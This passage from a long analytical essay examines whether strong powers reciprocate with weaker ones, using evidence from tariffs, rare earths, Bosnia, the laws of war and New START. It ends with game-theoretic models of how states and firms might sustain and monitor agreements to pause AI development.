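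The effect of China's retaliation against the United States is clearest in June and October 2025, when the United States relaxed export restrictions just after China had made rare earths harder to get. Neither falling share prices nor the tariff lawsuits gave the United States any reason to relax them. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says China's export controls "helped pressure Washington to back down". The cause of the May 2025 tariff cuts is less clear, because tariffs above 100 percent on both sides were stopping much of the trade and American shops faced shortages regardless of rare earth supplies.

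### A large market or an input that is hard to replace

The EU is a larger market than China but was no more effective at retaliating against the United States, so market size alone does not explain the results. The table compares four partners, using rounded American trade figures for 2024. The last column draws on Wiley Rein and on National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

| Partner | American goods it bought | Its sales to the United States, as a share of its economy | Response in 2025 | Tariff proposed in November 2026 |
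| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | $370 billion | 3% | Prepared tariffs, then shelved them | 15%, including ordinary duties |
| Canada | $350 billion | 18% | Imposed tariffs, then withdrew most | None in this round |
| China | $140 billion | 2% | Imposed tariffs and restricted minerals | Up to 20%, with lower rates or none on some goods |
| Vietnam | $13 billion | 29% | Offered to abolish its tariffs | Up to 35% |

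The EU bought more than twice as much from the United States as China did, but it accepted a 15 percent tariff without using that buying power. Its governments relied on the United States for defence and for help to Ukraine, which gave them a reason unrelated to trade to avoid a trade war. The EU's choice therefore does not show that threatening to restrict access to a large market is ineffective. The steel case of 2003 suggests that such a threat can work when a government is prepared to carry it out.

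Retaliation by itself did not help Canada. The United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 percent in August 2025, and Canada withdrew most of its own tariffs the next month. Canada did not cut off its large exports of oil and potash to the United States. Because 18 percent of its economy depended on sales to the United States, it was badly placed to withstand the American response to a cutoff.

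China could both withhold important materials, in this case rare earths, and endure the consequences. The US Geological Survey estimates that the United States imported only about $170 million of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, so China gave up little revenue to threaten industries worth many times more.

This is why the threat of withholding an input can deter a state that does not fear a tariff war. Suppose State A has payoffs T = 5 and R = 3, and gets 3.5 a round from a tariff war, which puts it in Deadlock. State B supplies a material that A needs, and without it A gets only 1 point a round until it finds a substitute. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points to A. The table shows what A gets by cheating.

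| Rounds A needs to replace the input | Value to A of cheating |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 32.2 |
| 3 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 28.8 |

If replacing the material takes four rounds or more, A keeps the bargain. The leverage therefore depends on how long A needs to find a substitute, and A can weaken it by developing one before cheating. The United States has similar leverage over China through advanced chips, which China is trying to learn to make.

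The evidence from trade suggests that controlling an input gives a state more leverage than having a large market, but it rests mainly on China, which also has the world's second-largest economy. China also won less than its reputation suggests. Its retaliation ended the 145 percent US tariff and eased some export restrictions, but the proposed 20 percent tariff would be added to the 25 percent that some Chinese goods have faced since 2018. If talks fail, the USTR could raise the proposed rate to as much as 40 percent, and China says it reserves the right to respond.

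A small state that supplies an irreplaceable input might do better than Antigua did, provided that the stronger side could not seize the input or quickly find another source. A buyer can reduce this kind of dependence over time, as Japan did with rare earths. In 2010, when Japan bought about 90 percent of its supply from China, Chinese exporters stopped shipping to it during a dispute over islands. Japan invested in an Australian producer, recycled more and used less, and within about a decade it had cut China's share to roughly 60 percent.

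## Do stronger powers answer like with like? The record in war and arms control

Customs figures show how a tariff affects an exporter, but no office keeps such records for the effect of threats or troop movements on a rival. Political scientists studying whether powers respond in kind to military and diplomatic actions have therefore built their own record from news reports.

### Scoring conduct from the news

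Schrodt, Gerner and colleagues define event data as codes for the interactions between international actors that the press reports. For each report, a person or a program records the date, who acted, towards whom, and what kind of act it was. A scale then turns the act into a number. The political scientist Joshua Goldstein's 1992 scale runs from −10 for a military attack to 8.3 for military aid. Adding up each week's scores gives one series for State A's conduct towards State B and another for B's conduct towards A.

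A simple test of reciprocity predicts A's conduct this week from what both sides did last week:

A this week = 0.5 × A last week + r × B last week + other influences.

The 0.5 is an invented figure for routine, since ministries mostly carry on with what they were doing. The researcher estimates r, which measures how A responds to B. If r is positive, A reciprocates, and if r is zero, B's conduct makes no difference. If r is negative, A becomes friendlier after hostility and more hostile after kindness, as a player in Chicken does. Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997) call this pattern bullying in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*.

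Suppose B makes one friendly move worth 10 points and reciprocates with an r of 0.3. The table shows both sides over four weeks, first if A also has an r of 0.3 and then if A is a bully with an r of −0.3.

| Weeks after B's move | A, reciprocating | B | A, bullying | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | −3.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

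If the rival reciprocates, the gesture starts a friendly exchange that slowly fades. A bully responds to it with hostility, and by the third week B has turned hostile too.

Real tests use a method called vector autoregression, which covers several past weeks and often three or more countries. They check whether B's past conduct improves a prediction of A's conduct that already uses A's own past. If it does, that is evidence that A responds to B but not proof, because a crisis elsewhere may make both governments more hostile, one a week later than the other. The timing can also mislead if A foresees B's move and responds before B makes it. John Freeman, who worked with Goldstein, warned in 1989 that the choice of days, months or years as the unit of time can create or hide a relation. Random errors in the news reports generally pull the estimate of r towards zero.

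A positive r also does not mean that relations are good, since two armies that shell each other every day are reciprocating. When a threat works, researchers have nothing to code, because the act it was meant to prevent never happens.

Rival explanations can fit the same events. *The Dynamics of Reciprocity, Accountability, and Credibility* compares four models of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which differ in whether public opinion and the parties' actions affect one another within the same month. In the model that fit best, Israeli opinion influenced all sides within the month. Leaving opinion out of the test might have made some of its effect look like reciprocity.

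### Washington, Moscow and Beijing

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman used event data to study relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. Game theorists, psychologists and statisticians had recommended something like tit for tat to such rivals. The psychologist Charles Osgood, for instance, proposed in 1962 that one superpower announce small concessions in advance and invite the other to match them.

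Critics doubted that governments behave this way. Some thought that bureaucracies merely repeat their own past behavior. Others thought that governments act on good forecasts of what a rival will do, which economists call rational expectations, so a move everyone foresaw should have no further effect when it comes. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, criticized earlier tests for errors of specification and measurement and for mostly leaving China out.

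The researchers found that the three powers reciprocated and that cooperative initiatives helped. Relations improved over the later decades in a pattern they called "two steps forward, one step back".

China was by far the weakest of the three. It had no nuclear weapon until 1964, and its economy was a fraction of either rival's. If reciprocity required equal strength, it should have been absent from China's relations with both superpowers. But China could hurt each superpower by moving closer to the other, and it moved closer to the United States after fighting Soviet troops on their shared border in 1969. The three-way rivalry may have given China the equality that reciprocity required, and China might have had less influence over a single superpower with no rival.

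The evidence that friendly initiatives help is weaker than the evidence that the powers reciprocated. Predicting the effect of a new policy of friendly gestures requires running the estimated equations forward, as in the table above. This assumes that the other government will keep responding by its old rule after it notices the policy. But if it comes to expect a concession every spring, it may wait for the next one instead of reciprocating.

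### Bullying in Bosnia

The two sides in the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995 were unequal. Bosnian Serb forces had inherited most of the Yugoslav army's heavy weapons there, and a United Nations arms embargo made it hard for the Bosnian government to catch up. Goldstein and Pevehouse used a computer to code news reports of the war, and built weekly measures of conflict and cooperation among the Serbs, the Bosnian government and the outside powers.

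A study of the Bosnian war found both reciprocity and bullying. After Serb attacks on the Bosnian government, the outside powers became more hostile to the Serbs, answering hostility with hostility on behalf of a third party. After NATO punished the Serbs, they became more cooperative towards the Bosnian government, whereas a side that repaid like with like would have hit back. In game theory terms, the Serb forces were in something like Chicken with NATO, because fighting on would have harmed them more than giving way.

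In the Bosnian war, Serb forces made concessions after NATO threatened or used force. In February 1994, NATO threatened air strikes after a shell killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, and Serb forces withdrew or handed over most of the heavy guns around the city. In August and September 1995, NATO bombed Serb positions for about two weeks, and the Serbs agreed to pull back their guns again. The parties agreed on peace terms in November.

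Other events fit less well. When NATO bombed Serb ammunition dumps in May 1995, Serb forces took hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage, and the bombing stopped. The Serbs could do little to NATO's aircraft, but they could reach the soldiers that NATO members had sent as peacekeepers. In the late summer of 1995, Croatian and Bosnian government troops were taking large areas of land from the Serbs, so the Serbs had reason to settle besides the bombing. The timing of NATO's strikes may also mislead, because NATO tended to strike after unusually violent weeks, which are often followed by calmer ones anyway.

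Weekly counts of civilians killed and harmed give a darker picture than news scores. Violence by the stronger Serb side against Muslim civilians did not respond to attacks on Serb civilians, whereas violence by the weaker Bosnian government side rose when Serb atrocities were increasing. Most international interventions did not reduce the killing. These findings can be consistent with the news scores, because a side may withdraw its guns and reopen talks under pressure while still killing civilians elsewhere.

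### Which rules of war do enemies keep?

Soldiers in the trenches made their own bargains, but governments have signed treaties on how to fight. Morrow argues in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) that these treaties work when both sides can enforce them through reciprocity. Ratification tells each side what the other will regard as a violation, so retaliation punishes a breach rather than starting a new kind of fighting.

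Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* tests this more fully. According to a review by the legal scholar Adam Chilton, the data cover the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow split each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan, and scored how well each country complied with the laws of war in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

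Enemies that had both ratified a treaty were more likely to restrain themselves, but they were also more likely to reciprocate, so a breach by one side was more likely to bring a breach by the other. When only one side had ratified, ratification increased that side's compliance only if it was a democracy.

Compliance also differed between rules and was worse where individuals had more opportunity to break them. Only a high command can order a gas attack, but any soldier can shoot a man who is surrendering. Such acts can start feuds by accident, because the enemy cannot tell whether they were ordered. Morrow (2014) expects reciprocity to enforce restraint when an army's own discipline fails, and some parties in some wars to break the rules for strategic advantage. Violations tended to come early in a war, when surprise is most valuable and a government hoping for a quick victory has little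 reason to worry about later retaliation.

These results have two weaknesses. First, as with the IMF's rule on payments, the governments that accept a rule may be those that would have kept it anyway. Second, when both sides in a war score badly, they may have been copying each other, or the war may have been brutal for reasons that affected both.

Experiments avoid the first problem. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton surveyed the public and found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply with the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do so. But such a survey measures what voters would approve of, and commanders face other pressures when they decide.

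### When the victim cannot retaliate

Poison gas allows a rough comparison, because governments decided whether to use it and the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use in war.

| Enemies | Had both ratified the ban? | Could both use gas on a large scale? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | Only Italy | Italy used it |
| Japan and China, 1937–45 | Only China | Only Japan | Japan used it |
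| Japan and the United States, 1941–45 | Neither | Both | No large-scale use |
| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Both | Neither used it on the battlefield |

In these four cases, the ability to answer in kind predicts restraint better than ratification does. Japan used gas against one enemy but not against another in the same years, and President Roosevelt had publicly threatened to retaliate. But four famous cases prove little, and the First World War is a clear exception. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, Britain answered with chlorine at Loos that September, and both went on using gas until the end of the war. Each side could retaliate and did, but this did not restore restraint.

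Germany's treatment of prisoners shows a similar contrast. About 4 percent of the British and American soldiers it captured in the Second World War died in captivity, compared with about 58 percent of Soviet prisoners (about 3.3 million of some 5.7 million). Britain and the United States held large numbers of Germans, while in 1941 the Soviet Union held few and Germany expected to win within months. The Soviet Union had also not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners. Neither fact fully explains the difference, because the German leadership was fighting a war of annihilation in the east and planned to let millions of people starve there.

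A militarily weak side can still have leverage over a strong one on a particular issue. In June and September 1965, the Viet Cong announced that it had killed American prisoners in retaliation for South Vietnam's executions of Viet Cong members. The United States pressed South Vietnam to apply the Geneva Conventions and extended prisoner-of-war status to many captured guerrillas, partly in the hope of better treatment for captured Americans. Peeler, who studied American prisoner policy in Vietnam and the war on terror, argues that the Geneva Conventions keep expectations of reciprocity in their secondary rules, which govern how a state may respond to an enemy's continued violations.

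The Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against prisoners, so an army may not lawfully kill captives in return for the murder of its men. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that, in practice, restraint depends on each side expecting it of the other, even where the legal texts deny this.

Some strong armies restrain themselves without fear of retaliation. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition took more than 80,000 Iraqi prisoners, while Iraq took a few dozen. Iraq beat some of the captured airmen and showed them on television, but the coalition kept to the Geneva Conventions. Its other reasons for doing so included its own military law, opinion at home and the wish to encourage more Iraqis to surrender.

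When a victim is too weak to threaten retaliation, other states can also do so. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* examines wars between states and finds that armies obey the ban on deliberately targeting civilians when they have strong reason to expect coercion from third parties, especially democracies. Civilians' protection then depends on whether an outsider is strong enough and willing to act, as NATO eventually was in Bosnia.

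### The matched cuts of 1991

The nuclear rivalry between the United States and Russia is the closest to a contest of equals, because each could destroy the other even after being attacked first. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same.

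Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps and added some of his own. Boris Yeltsin renewed and extended the promises for Russia in January 1992. The two sides signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. This exchange was close to what Osgood had proposed thirty years earlier, and much faster than negotiation.

But it was an easy case. The United States gave up little, because its short-range shells would have landed in a newly reunited Germany or in a Poland that was no longer an enemy. It also feared that the Soviet government, which had survived a coup attempt in August, might lose control of its warheads. Washington would probably have made many of these cuts even if Moscow had done nothing, and Moscow had its own reasons to bring scattered warheads home. The game may have been closer to a Stag Hunt, or even Harmony, than to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

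Without inspections, outsiders could not tell how much of the promise Russia kept, because their estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 had ranged from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000. American officials have since accused Russia of not completing the cuts. In February 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticised New START, the last treaty to limit the two countries' nuclear forces, for not covering them (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

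### New START: losing the inspections, keeping the limits

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. They also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. These measures let each side detect a breach long before it could alter the nuclear balance.

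Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. It suspended the treaty on 21 February 2023. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry blames the suspension on the Biden administration's "extremely hostile policy" and American missile defences. It also says that Russia promised at the same time to stay within the numerical limits and that the United States did the same.

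The United States retaliated in kind on inspections and data. By June 2023 it had stopped sending its twice-yearly figures, most notifications and missile test data, and had revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It said it would reverse each step if Russia returned to compliance. This careful use of specific reciprocity failed to change Russia's behaviour. Russia had already decided it could do without the information, so withholding it was a weak penalty. The quarrel that mattered to Moscow was over Ukraine, and linking the two issues spread that quarrel to arms control.

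The numerical limits did better. Each side could punish a breach by loading more warheads onto its own missiles. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, of which about 1,770 are deployed. Most of the others are in storage and could be loaded if needed. (The deployed figure is above the treaty limit of 1,550 partly because it includes tactical bombs in Europe and because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.)

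The limits may have held for some reason other than retaliation, however. According to *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, both countries had planned their force modernisation on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's levels. Adding warheads would have disrupted those plans. Routine, which Goldstein and Freeman had to separate from reciprocity, would produce the same steady numbers.

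### After the treaty expired

On 22 September 2025, President Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one year after the treaty ended if the United States did too. Trump called this a "good idea" but gave no formal reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that both parties were now "free to choose their next steps". Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, as PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reported. The next day, the ministry's spokeswoman said that its position had not changed, according to TASS (2026).

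The two Russian statements are compatible because one concerns legal duty and the other current policy. Together they describe tit for tat without a treaty. The American side made no matching promise, and DiNanno said that the United States could use its stored warheads "if directed by the president".

The administration's supporters had a serious argument for refusing to prolong the treaty's limits. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argued that Russia had flouted the treaty for years before it stopped implementing it, so the limits would have bound only the United States (NIPP 2026). It also argued that the United States needed to prepare for two nuclear peers, Russia and China. If Russia was keeping to the numbers, the claim that only the United States would have been bound is overstated, but without inspections Washington could check this only with its own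 intelligence. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, gave the Senate the opposite advice, warning that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia might add its own faster.

Both camps relied on the threat of retaliation. According to CBS News, a witness named Morrison told senators that only the threat of "a compelling response" can reliably enforce an arms treaty. Gottemoeller feared such a response from Russia.

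Relations then reached a stalemate. In July, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that Washington had chosen an arms race by declining to keep the limits voluntarily, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. In August, a source told Kommersant, another Russian newspaper, that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. In October, Putin again said that Russia was ready to talk, while Ryabkov confirmed that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject, Vedomosti reported. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

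China is the main obstacle to a new treaty on American terms. Washington wants to limit China's growing arsenal, but Beijing says that the United States and Russia, which together hold about 86 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, must cut theirs first. A ceiling at present levels would keep China in third place, while a common ceiling of 1,550 warheads would let it build up to that number. So in this case the weaker party is holding out, because it prefers to bargain when it is stronger.

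### Who gets into the record

Across these cases, a strong power is more likely to repay like with like when the other side, or somebody acting for it, can hurt that power on the issue in question. Viet Cong guerrillas could do that through the prisoners they held, and China could do it by changing sides. Strong powers may have treated weak states differently in cases that left no evidence.

Suppose that strong states press weak ones in 200 disputes. In 100 of them the weak state can retaliate, and it resists in 80. In the other 100 it cannot, and it resists in only 10. The strong state backs down in 48 of the first group and 1 of the second. A researcher who studies only the 90 confrontations will find that the strong state backed down in 54 percent of them, but it backed down in only about a quarter of all 200 disputes, because most of the states that could not retaliate gave way without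 a confrontation.

Among equals, the bias can run in the opposite direction. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain each kept gas in reserve for nearly six years and never used it on the other's troops. If fear of retaliation was the reason, reciprocity worked, but a time-series test would have missed it because there were no attacks or responses to record. Morrow's data have a related gap. They include only states that went to war, so they leave out pairs that stayed at peace because each feared the other.

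Arms treaties are subject to a third kind of selection. The United States negotiated equal ceilings with Moscow because Moscow could destroy it, and it has never offered them to a country without nuclear weapons. The Budapest Memorandum of 1994 comes closest to an unequal bargain. In it, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory. Ukraine had sent the last of them to Russia by 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine probably could not have used the warheads, since Moscow controlled the launch codes, but once they were gone it had no comparable threat to answer a breach with.

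## Can one side end the game? Agreements to restrain AI

Ukraine gave up its warheads by agreement, but a surprise attack can also destroy a state's ability to retaliate. Axelrod and Keohane warned that this risk makes reciprocity less reliable in security affairs than in trade.

Germany's war plan in 1914 depended on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its whole army to the front. When Russia mobilised at the end of July, each day of waiting made the plan less likely to work, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. The plan failed at the Marne in early September, and the war lasted four more years. The German generals were wrong about their chances, but because they believed they could win quickly, later dealings with France and Russia mattered little to them.

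The tariff game leaves this danger out, because State B can always answer State A's tariffs with its own. Suppose instead that a breach by A has a chance q of ending the game in A's favour. A gets T in the round in which it cheats. After that, with chance q, it gets a payoff D in every round and B can do nothing about it. Otherwise B retaliates permanently and A gets P. Writing δ for the discount factor, cheating does not pay if

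R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qD + (1 − q)P],

which means that q can be no higher than

[R − (1 − δ)T − δP] / [δ(D − P)].

This formula adds a decisive breach to the earlier threshold for permanent retaliation. Axelrod and Keohane did not publish it, and the values of D in the table are invented. T, R and P are 5, 3 and 1, as before.

| Discount factor | Highest q at which A keeps the bargain, if D = 4 | Highest q, if D = 10 |
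| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

If a breach could not be decisive, any state with a discount factor above 0.5 would keep this bargain. When a breach can be decisive, even unlimited patience is not enough if q is too high, because a patient state also values a permanent victory more. As the discount factor approaches 1, the limit on q approaches (R − P)/(D − P), which is 0.67 or 0.22 in the two cases here. Above that limit, longer dealings cannot sustain the bargain, and the two sides have to make a decisive breach less likely or less rewarding.

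Advanced AI may make such a breach possible. Many who expect AI to match or surpass people at every mental task also expect that the first state to control it would gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. If they are right, D is very large, and an agreement to hold back would survive only if a secret advance had little chance of success.

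### How long the other side has to respond

A secret advance takes time to become decisive, and the other side can respond in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long this response window would be if two countries agreed to pause. In the model, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep building data centres, and the leader is six months ahead.

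If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which is learning from the leader's more advanced systems. In Gan's main example, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. But diffusion fades as the follower catches up and has less left to learn, and the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

In a simpler version, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. The time to catch up is then (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times the lead, where u is the speed of diffusion when the leader stops divided by the speed of the follower's own research. At u = 3.9 the multiplier is 2, so a follower six months behind takes a year to catch up.

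This window shrinks even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that compute, the chips and data centres that AI research runs on, doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause begins at the same level of capability as one that starts on the first day, but it has four times the research capacity, so it catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The gap between the two countries' AI systems looks the same throughout the pause.

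Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a secret programme. In this example, each country gets 3.2 for an advance that its rival doesn't answer (T), 2.5 from a mutual pause (R), 1 from an open race (P) and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances (S). Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month, so a secret programme goes unnoticed for the whole window of w months with probability e^(−mw). If the other side finds it in time, the race resumes and both get 1. If not, the cheat gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

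2.5 ≥ 1 + e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1).

The chance of going unnoticed must therefore be no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. This is the same limit as before, (R − P)/(D − P), where D is now the prize of a successful breakout. To meet it, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Each country loses 27 times m points to monitoring, and will not accept a loss greater than the 1.5 points it gains from a pause rather than a race. The table follows from Gan's figures.

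| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | What remains of the 1.5-point gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would still be worth keeping at month 31.8, where the model stops applying. By then the follower would need more time to catch up than remains in the planned 36-month pause, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin.

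Other factors also change how long the agreement lasts. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement again lasts only until month 10.9. This suggests that an agreement would last longer if it also slowed the building of data centres, but Gan does not model such a limit.

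### How much to read into the dates

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and the months are not forecasts. Several inputs, including the six-month lead and the year to catch up, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of the group's plans, the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence to guide the choice.

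These dates depend heavily on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. In the underlying scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, against 2.3 percent for a full 36-month pause. Given those risks, the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart the race. As in the game of Chicken, its threat to respond is not believable, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement therefore works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth less and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

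Deterrence in this model also allows most secret programmes to succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout still has a 68 percent chance of going unnoticed until it is too late. Even if both countries put their whole gain into monitoring at the start of the pause, the chance would be 51 percent. The countries accept these odds only because Gan makes being overtaken a mild loss, 0.6 instead of the 1 from an open race. A government that expected a rival's lead to be permanent would want much better odds, which in this example would take more than its whole gain.

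Being overtaken may also not matter so much. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response until the planned restart overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first. Gan's result therefore applies only if a country can exploit a temporary lead before the other regains it.

The direction of the effect depends less on these choices. A secret programme that starts later catches up sooner, as long as compute grows during the pause and the follower can do some research of its own.

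### Closely matched rivals have less time

Rough equality seems to help reciprocity in trade, but in Gan's model closely matched rivals find it harder to keep an agreement.

| The two countries | Response window at the start (months) | Last month at which the agreement is worth keeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month gap, follower relies mostly on diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six-month gap, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |
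| No gap, and a 6-month lead would be decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| No gap, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| No gap, and an 18-month lead would be decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

In the first row, the follower's own research is worth what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute, so the follower slows to a crawl as it gets near. A follower with as much compute as the leader does not slow down, and it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter. When the two are level, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, and the window depends on how big a lead it needs. ("A 12-month lead" here means the progress that a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months.)

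A head start gives the leader time to detect a breach by the follower and respond, which it loses if the two sides are equal. But the leader may also cheat, and then the follower has to find out and respond from behind. Gan does not work out how long that would take. The main example assumes that the follower's side has a year and can recover an even share of control by restarting. The claim that a weak state cannot hold a strong one to its word is about this case.

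When Gan also lets the time to respond to a leader's breach shrink and treats a 12-month lead as decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. A larger head start might therefore make an agreement safer for the leader but worthless to the follower.

Unequal expectations about the outcome of a race can also shorten an agreement. If the leader expects 60 percent of control after a race and the follower 40 percent, the agreement lasts only until month 2.9, because the follower has less to gain from the pause and is more tempted to break out. If the follower instead expects 55 percent, the agreement lasts until month 25.7.

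### A disaster that would hit both sides

In Gan's agreement, a country complies because its rival can respond. The danger of AI might restrain developers even if nobody retaliates. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms that can each change the speed of their AI development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

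Racing means developing at top speed, and pacing essentially means keeping development level with safety. Which of them lasts depends on how the risk of disaster during a race compares with two amounts of profit growth: the extra growth both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together, and the larger amount a firm gives up by slowing down alone.

- If the risk is below the first amount, the firms race. Pacing together permanently is not an equilibrium, because a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does.
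- If the risk is between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down.
- If the risk is above the second amount, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not, since a firm that is ahead does better to wait for its rival at the safety line.

The three cases correspond roughly to three of the games in the first section. The table uses growth rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, but the calculation is not theirs. For simplicity, it holds the risk constant and has each firm choose once whether to pace or race permanently, without responding to the other. The payoffs are multiples of current profits per unit of time.

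| Risk of disaster during a race | Race alone (T) | Both pace (R) | Both race (P) | Pace alone (S) | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Stag Hunt |

Even at a risk of 0.9, a firm would race if its rival kept pacing regardless, so pacing depends on how the rival would respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, which removes the reward for pulling ahead. A firm would hold back even if its rival never retaliated only at the highest risk.

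Secrecy matters for the same reason as in Gan's model. AI firms often have more advanced systems than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can then race unseen and build a lead that its rival never closes. At low risk the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the delay, but at high risk they can sustain it however long the delay, although racing together is also an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers in the table, the longest delay at which they can sustain it is about seven times longer at a risk of 0.9 than at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased systems.

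They say the results might also apply to the United States and China, but the players in their model are profit-making firms. A leading firm makes its rival poorer but never puts it out of business, so only a disaster can end the game, and it ends it for both firms. A government may fear domination by a rival as much as it fears a disaster. The firms also know the risk and agree about it, whereas governments and AI developers disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

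### Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt

The debate over an AI race between states also centers on whether a state does better by winning alone (T) or through mutual restraint (R). Advocates of racing generally treat the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one side's restraint gives the other an opportunity to win.

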